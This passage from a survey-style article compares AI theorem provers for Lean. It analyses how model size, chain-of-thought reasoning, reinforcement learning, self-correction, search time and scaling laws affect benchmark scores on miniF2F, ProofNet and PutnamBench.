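When these three smaller provers were rerun on miniF2F, DeepSeek's 7B scored 1.7 points below its makers' figure, Goedel's 32B 2.3 points below and Goedel's 8B 5.2 points below. The 671B would probably have scored lower in a rerun too. If it had dropped as much as DeepSeek's 7B, it would lead Goedel's 8B by three problems, so the order of those two depends on who runs the test. Goedel's 32B stays ahead of the 671B on miniF2F and PutnamBench either way.

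The two smallest provers allow a fairer comparison of training methods, because the same team reran both. Goedel's 8B leads DeepSeek's 7B by 5.5 points on miniF2F, but it trails slightly on ProofNet and solves about five PutnamBench problems, compared with DeepSeek's ten. The Goedel method's improvement at this size seems narrower than the miniF2F scores suggest.

The 671B model's lead on ProofNet looks more solid. DeepSeek's 7B dropped from a reported 23.0% to 18.1% when OProver's team reran it there, and the same drop would leave the 671B at 25.6%, still ahead of Goedel's 32B. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) also reports 22.0% for Goedel's 32B, on a version of ProofNet with some faulty statements replaced. But size alone does not explain the lead, since LongCat's own 560B prover solved only 19.9% in the same tests when it wrote whole proofs without tools.

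Kimi-K2.5, a general-purpose model with a trillion parameters but no specialised training, did worse still. It scored 76.6% on miniF2F and 1.2% on PutnamBench in the LongCat team's tests.

Unlike all of these, Zhu and colleagues' own provers make each attempt in a session of up to 30 turns, in which the model can edit files, search Lean's library and run the checker. The models were trained on recorded sessions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another large teacher. Each had eight attempts per problem.

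| Model in the daVinci-Prover setup, 8 attempts | Parameters | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller student | 9B | 93.9% | 52.7% | 24.9% |
| Larger student | 35B (3B active) | 94.3% | 53.8% | 26.5% |
| Teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B (13B active) | 95.9% | 56.5% | 39.7% |

The 9B model solves about five times as many PutnamBench problems as Goedel's 32B did in the reruns. We can't tell from these figures how much of that difference comes from training, because the 9B model's sessions, with 30 turns and a library search, are far bigger attempts than a single proof. Comparisons within the table are safer. The 9B student solves five fewer problems than its teacher on miniF2F and about 100 fewer on PutnamBench. As with the two DeepSeek provers, the smaller model nearly matches the larger one on the easier benchmark but falls well behind on the harder one, although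 here teacher and student also differ in how they were trained.

### The current leaders

ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved all but one miniF2F problem, which is still the highest score in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, whose records run to October 2026. It is a specialised prover, and ByteDance has not disclosed its size or the total number of attempts. HILBERT, a system from September 2025, solved 99.2% by combining two models. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro breaks a problem into smaller statements, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proves many of them. On the problems that needed breaking up, HILBERT averaged 548 calls to the general model and 391 to the prover.

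The two systems with perfect scores on PutnamBench are Logical Intelligence's Aleph and Lwin's agent. Lwin's agent runs on Claude Opus 5, a general model with no published parameter count. LongCat's 560B-parameter prover solves 41.5% of the problems with up to 220 attempts each, using tools and a search over proof outlines.

These leaders' scores cannot be plotted against model size, and cost is a poor substitute for size. Aleph cost about sixteen times as much per problem as Lwin's agent for the same perfect score. Cost depends on the price per token, output length and the number of calls, so a cheap result could come from a small model or a large one that needed few attempts. Even a published parameter count would explain little about the score of a system like HILBERT. Goedel's 32B model scores 88.1% alone at 32 attempts, and the rest of HILBERT's 99.2% comes from some combination of Gemini's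 ability, the way the system divides problems, and hundreds of extra calls.

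## Experiments that change one factor at a time

HILBERT and a prover working alone differ in model size, training and search, so HILBERT's score can't show how much each contributes. A few teams have changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed or nearly fixed.

### Size and reasoning in DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Each DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model uses the same weights in direct and chain-of-thought mode, and only the prompt differs. Ren and colleagues tested two model sizes in both modes, which is in effect a two-by-two experiment.

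| miniF2F, 32 attempts | 7B | 671B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mode | 68.0% | 73.8% | 5.8 points |
| Chain-of-thought mode | 75.6% | 82.4% | 6.8 points |
| Gain from reasoning | 7.6 points | 8.6 points | |

Adding reasoning raises the score slightly more than switching to the larger model does, and the 7B model with reasoning beats the 671B model without it by about four problems. Doing both gives roughly the sum of the two gains. Reasoning raises the large model's score by one point more than the small model's, but scores vary enough between repeated runs that this difference could be chance.

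Comparing the modes isolates a single factor better than comparing the sizes, because the 7B and 671B models also started from different base models. However, the reasoning mode received more training, since the final reinforcement learning stage was meant to improve it. The 671B model also reasons slightly in direct mode. It often inserts short comments in ordinary language between lines of proof, and its direct outputs average 762 tokens, compared with 443 for the 7B model.

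One long reasoning attempt by the 7B model takes about as much compute as ten short attempts. At the smallest budget, the short attempts do better. A single long attempt succeeds 58.6% of the time, while ten short ones must score at least 59.1%, by the same straight-line argument used for the two model sizes.

Short attempts don't catch up at larger budgets. The 7B model scores 75.6% with 32 long attempts. It scores 73.2% with 1,024 short attempts, which use three times as many tokens in total as the long ones, and 75.0% with 8,192 short attempts, which use 25 times as many. Reasoning therefore lets the model solve some problems that it almost never solves directly, besides making it reliable on problems it could already solve.

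Reasoning raises the 7B model's score by 0.38 in log-odds. The July Kimina models gain 0.42 per tenfold increase in size, so a model would have to be about eight times as large to gain as much as it does from reasoning. Reasoning uses ten times as many tokens, so on miniF2F the two ways of using more computation look roughly equally effective at this size. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate comes from a different model family.

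On harder benchmarks, the gains from size and reasoning are no longer additive, because reasoning helps the larger model more. With 32 attempts on ProofNet, reasoning adds 1.4 points to the 7B model's score and 6.7 to the 671B's. On ProverBench, DeepSeek's own set of 325 mostly textbook problems, it adds 1.3 and 3.4. The contrast is largest on PutnamBench, where reasoning raises the number of problems the 671B model solves from 16 to 49 with 1,024 attempts. Reasoning helped the 7B model little there, if at all, even if all of that model's suspect direct proofs were invalid.

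ProofNet is a partial exception, because the gains there are nearly equal (4.9 and 5.9 points) at 1,024 attempts. But the large difference on PutnamBench suggests that long reasoning helps on hard problems only when the model is good enough to reason about them. If so, one can't divide the 671B model's success on PutnamBench into separate shares for size and reasoning.

### Two days of reinforcement learning

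The Numina team tested a single training stage, reinforcement learning, on the two smallest provers in its July 2025 family, which had until then learned only by imitating larger models. *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025), the team's article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes 48 hours of this training for the 1.7B prover on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

At each step, the prover received 256 inputs and generated eight outputs for each. Half the inputs were for writing a new proof and half were for repairing a failed one. An output earned a reward of 1 only if it had a block of reasoning followed by a block of code and Lean accepted the proof. The team removed problems that earlier models had solved more than half the time, duplicated the hard ones, and used Google's Gemini to write variants.

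| miniF2F, 32 attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.85% | 71.30% |
| 1.7B | 72.95% | 76.23% |
| 1.7B, with one repair of each failed proof | 75.41% | 77.87% |

(The article's introduction gives 76.63% for the 1.7B model, which is one problem more than in its results table.)

Two days of training gained the 1.7B model eight problems, closing two thirds of its twelve-problem gap with the distilled 8B model. In log-odds the gain is 0.17, about what the July Kimina slope predicts from making the model 2.6 times as large. The 0.6B model gained six problems, equivalent to slightly less than doubling its size.

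These gains are useful for the resources they require, but much smaller than the differences between whole training recipes. For example, DeepSeek's 7B prover was 1.13 ahead of its predecessor in log-odds. Reinforcement learning also didn't help the 0.6B model catch up with the 1.7B model, since the gap between them grew from ten problems to twelve.

The gain of eight problems could partly be luck, although the scores rose at both sizes. The models also practised on more problems, and the 1.7B model's outputs grew longer, so the type of training wasn't the only thing that changed. The team didn't report a control run with the same amount of extra fine-tuning, which would show how much of the gain came from the reward itself.

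### Self-correction and weight averaging in Goedel-Prover-V2

Lin and colleagues tested several parts of the Goedel recipe separately. They ran both model sizes with and without self-correction, allowing up to two repairs per attempt.

| miniF2F | 32 attempts | 128 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 84.6% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| 8B with self-correction | 86.7% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| 32B | 88.1% | 90.5% | 91.8% |
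| 32B with self-correction | 90.4% | 91.9% | 92.6% |

At 32 attempts, self-correction adds 2.1 points to the 8B model's score and 2.3 to the 32B model's. Increasing the size from 8B to 32B adds 3.5 points without self-correction and 3.7 with it. The 8B model with self-correction scores 86.7%, still below the 32B model's 88.1% without it.

Part of the gain from self-correction comes from writing more proofs. On miniF2F, 32 attempts with two repairs each produce up to 96 proofs and score almost as well as 128 plain attempts, so two rounds of repair are only slightly better than starting again. On PutnamBench, self-correction raised the number of problems the 32B model solved from 43 to 57, with 32 attempts per problem. This gain is much larger, but there is no plain run of 96 or 128 attempts to compare it with.

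More rounds of repair made a clearer difference. When Lin and colleagues extended the model's context to 128,000 tokens and allowed five repairs per attempt, it averaged 92.7% with 32 attempts, or up to 192 proofs per problem. Without repair, the same model scored 91.0% with 256 attempts and 92.2% with 8,192.

In this longer setup, they also removed Lean's error messages from the prompt while still letting the model revise its proofs, and the score fell significantly. This is one of the best-controlled results available. The weights and the number of revisions stayed the same, so the messages themselves help, beyond the chance to try again. Removing the model's earlier reasoning but keeping its failed proof lowered the score only slightly.

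Other teams disagree about whether repairing a failed proof beats starting over. *Pythagoras-Prover* argues that repair works well at low budgets but becomes less reliable when the first proof contains an early logical error, because the repaired versions often keep it. Repairs also take more compute than their token counts suggest, since the model has to attend to all the earlier text as it writes. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026), however, reports that repair beat repeated independent attempts for every general-purpose model it tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, at budgets of up to 32. Those tests used samples of 50 problems, so a single problem changes a score by two percentage points. Both results may also be right, if stronger models are better at abandoning a bad idea.

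Lin and colleagues also tested the model after 60, 80 and 90 steps of reinforcement learning. Pass@1 kept rising with more steps. Pass@32 levelled off without self-correction but kept rising with it, perhaps because the earlier fine-tuning had included few good examples of repairs. When the team averaged the trained weights with the earlier ones, giving the earlier weights a larger share lowered pass@1, but pass@32 was highest at an intermediate mixture. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm seemed to matter less, since the team found no significant differences among several popular variants.

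Lin and colleagues present generated problems of graded difficulty as one of their three main innovations, but they don't report a model trained without them, so the problems' contribution to the 84.6% is unknown. The closest available evidence is the seven-point gain that the 4B Pythagoras model made from its rewritten statements, but that stage added new problems and extra training at the same time.

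### What a scaling law for proofs can predict

All of these experiments measure accepted proofs. Research on model size more often measures prediction loss, which is cheaper and varies more smoothly. At each token, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction, at 99%, costs 0.01, and a coin flip costs 0.69. A scaling law describes how the average loss $L$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training data $D$:

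$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the last is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers fit the constants $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ to many training runs. The exponents determine how fast each term shrinks. If $a$ is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the size term.

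*Most of a Formal Proof is Forced*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies this approach to Lean. It reports a small floor and exponents, for both size and data, that are three to four times as large as those for natural language. If the size exponent were 0.3 for natural language, it would be 0.9 to 1.2 for proofs, and a tenfold increase in size would cut the size term to between an eighth and a sixteenth of its value. According to the paper, the size term becomes too small to matter at about 30 million parameters, and beyond that size "loss is set by effective data alone".

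The explanation is that formal proofs are highly predictable. The goal and the surrounding code largely determine the next token, and most of the uncertainty is at a few decision points, such as `use a - 1, b - 1, 1` in the Putnam proof about composite numbers. The paper uses this pattern to reduce the computation needed for proof search, calling the model once per step, and reports "nontrivial empirical performance" after supervised fine-tuning alone.

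A 30-million-parameter model is a twentieth of the size of the smallest Kimina prover, which has 0.6B parameters. The 72B Kimina model solves 37 more miniF2F problems than the 0.6B model, although the result, read literally, seems to imply that the two should perform equally well with the same data.

Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on the few tokens that matter while its average loss over all tokens barely changes. The chance that a model writes out a particular proof of $T$ tokens is $e^{-T\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its average loss on that proof. Suppose a proof has 400 tokens, and two models are certain of all but three. One model gives the right choice a 10% probability at each of those three, and the other gives it 20%. Their average losses are 0.017 and 0.012, which would look almost identical on a graph. But the first model writes the proof on average once in 1,000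 attempts, and the second once in 125. With 32 attempts, their chances of success are 3% and 23%.

The example is invented, and it doesn't show that larger provers do better at decision points. To find out whether they do, someone would have to measure the loss at those points separately for each model size.

There are other ways to reconcile the findings. Current provers do much of their reasoning in thousands of tokens of ordinary language before the proof starts. That text is far less predictable than Lean code, so size could matter there even if it doesn't for the code. A low loss on typical proofs is also weak evidence of performance on competition problems unlike those in the training data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that, across the field, clear scaling laws exist only for how loss depends on parameters when the training and test text come from the same fixed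 distribution. Those laws don't cover pass rates after reinforcement learning.

### Low loss and successful proofs in 2023

An older experiment shows that loss and proving success do not always improve together. Gloeckle, Rozière and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature-scaled large language models for Lean proofstep prediction*, tested 45 saved versions of a 1.5B prover from five training runs and compared each version's success rate with its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss.

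Across all 45 versions, those with lower perplexity tended to prove more theorems, and perplexity explained about half the variation in success. Among the 22 versions with the lowest perplexity, those with slightly higher perplexity tended to prove more theorems, though the relationship was weak. This prover searched tactic by tactic, so it benefited from varied suggestions, and training for the lowest loss did not select for variety.

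Perplexity predicted success better after the team flattened the model's probabilities with temperature scaling. Choosing model versions by this adjusted perplexity raised benchmark scores by up to four points.

### Larger models against more search

The same team tested whether a larger model is worth the search time it uses up. The team believed this was the first study of how model size affects complete theorem proving. It fine-tuned Code Llama, Meta's family of models for programming, on 204,000 proof steps from Lean's mathematical library. The 7B and 13B models were standard versions, while the 1.5B model had an older architecture and a similar training recipe. Each model then had the same time limit to prove each of 2,000 theorems from the library.

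| Model | Proved in 10 minutes | Proved in 20 minutes | Proof states explored, average | Suggested tactics that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.2% | 58.0% | 30 | 14.7% |
| 7B | 57.7% | 59.9% | 17 | 14.9% |
| 13B | 51.5% | 55.7% | 4 | 19.6% |

(The last two columns are for the 10-minute limit.)

The 13B model made the best suggestions but proved the fewest theorems. It was so slow that it explored only about four positions per theorem, while the 1.5B model explored 30. Doubling the time helped the 13B model most and cut its deficit against the 7B model from 6.2 points to 4.2, which supports the view that it proved fewer theorems because it lacked time. The standard error of each score is about 1.1 points with 2,000 theorems, so the 7B model's small lead over the 1.5B model may be due to chance, but the 13B model's deficit is too large to be explained that way.

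Before the main test, Gloeckle and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature for each model size, so the 13B model did not lose merely because it used a temperature suited to a smaller one. They also found that a 7B model fine-tuned from Code Llama reached lower perplexity than one fine-tuned from Llama 2, a general-purpose model of the same size, though their own results suggest not relying too heavily on perplexity.

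Two years later, the Kimina teams reported that results improved with model size, but their tests fixed the number of attempts, so a model's speed did not affect its score. Under a time limit, a larger model produces fewer suggestions, and the 13B model's suggestions in 2023 were not better by enough to make up for this.
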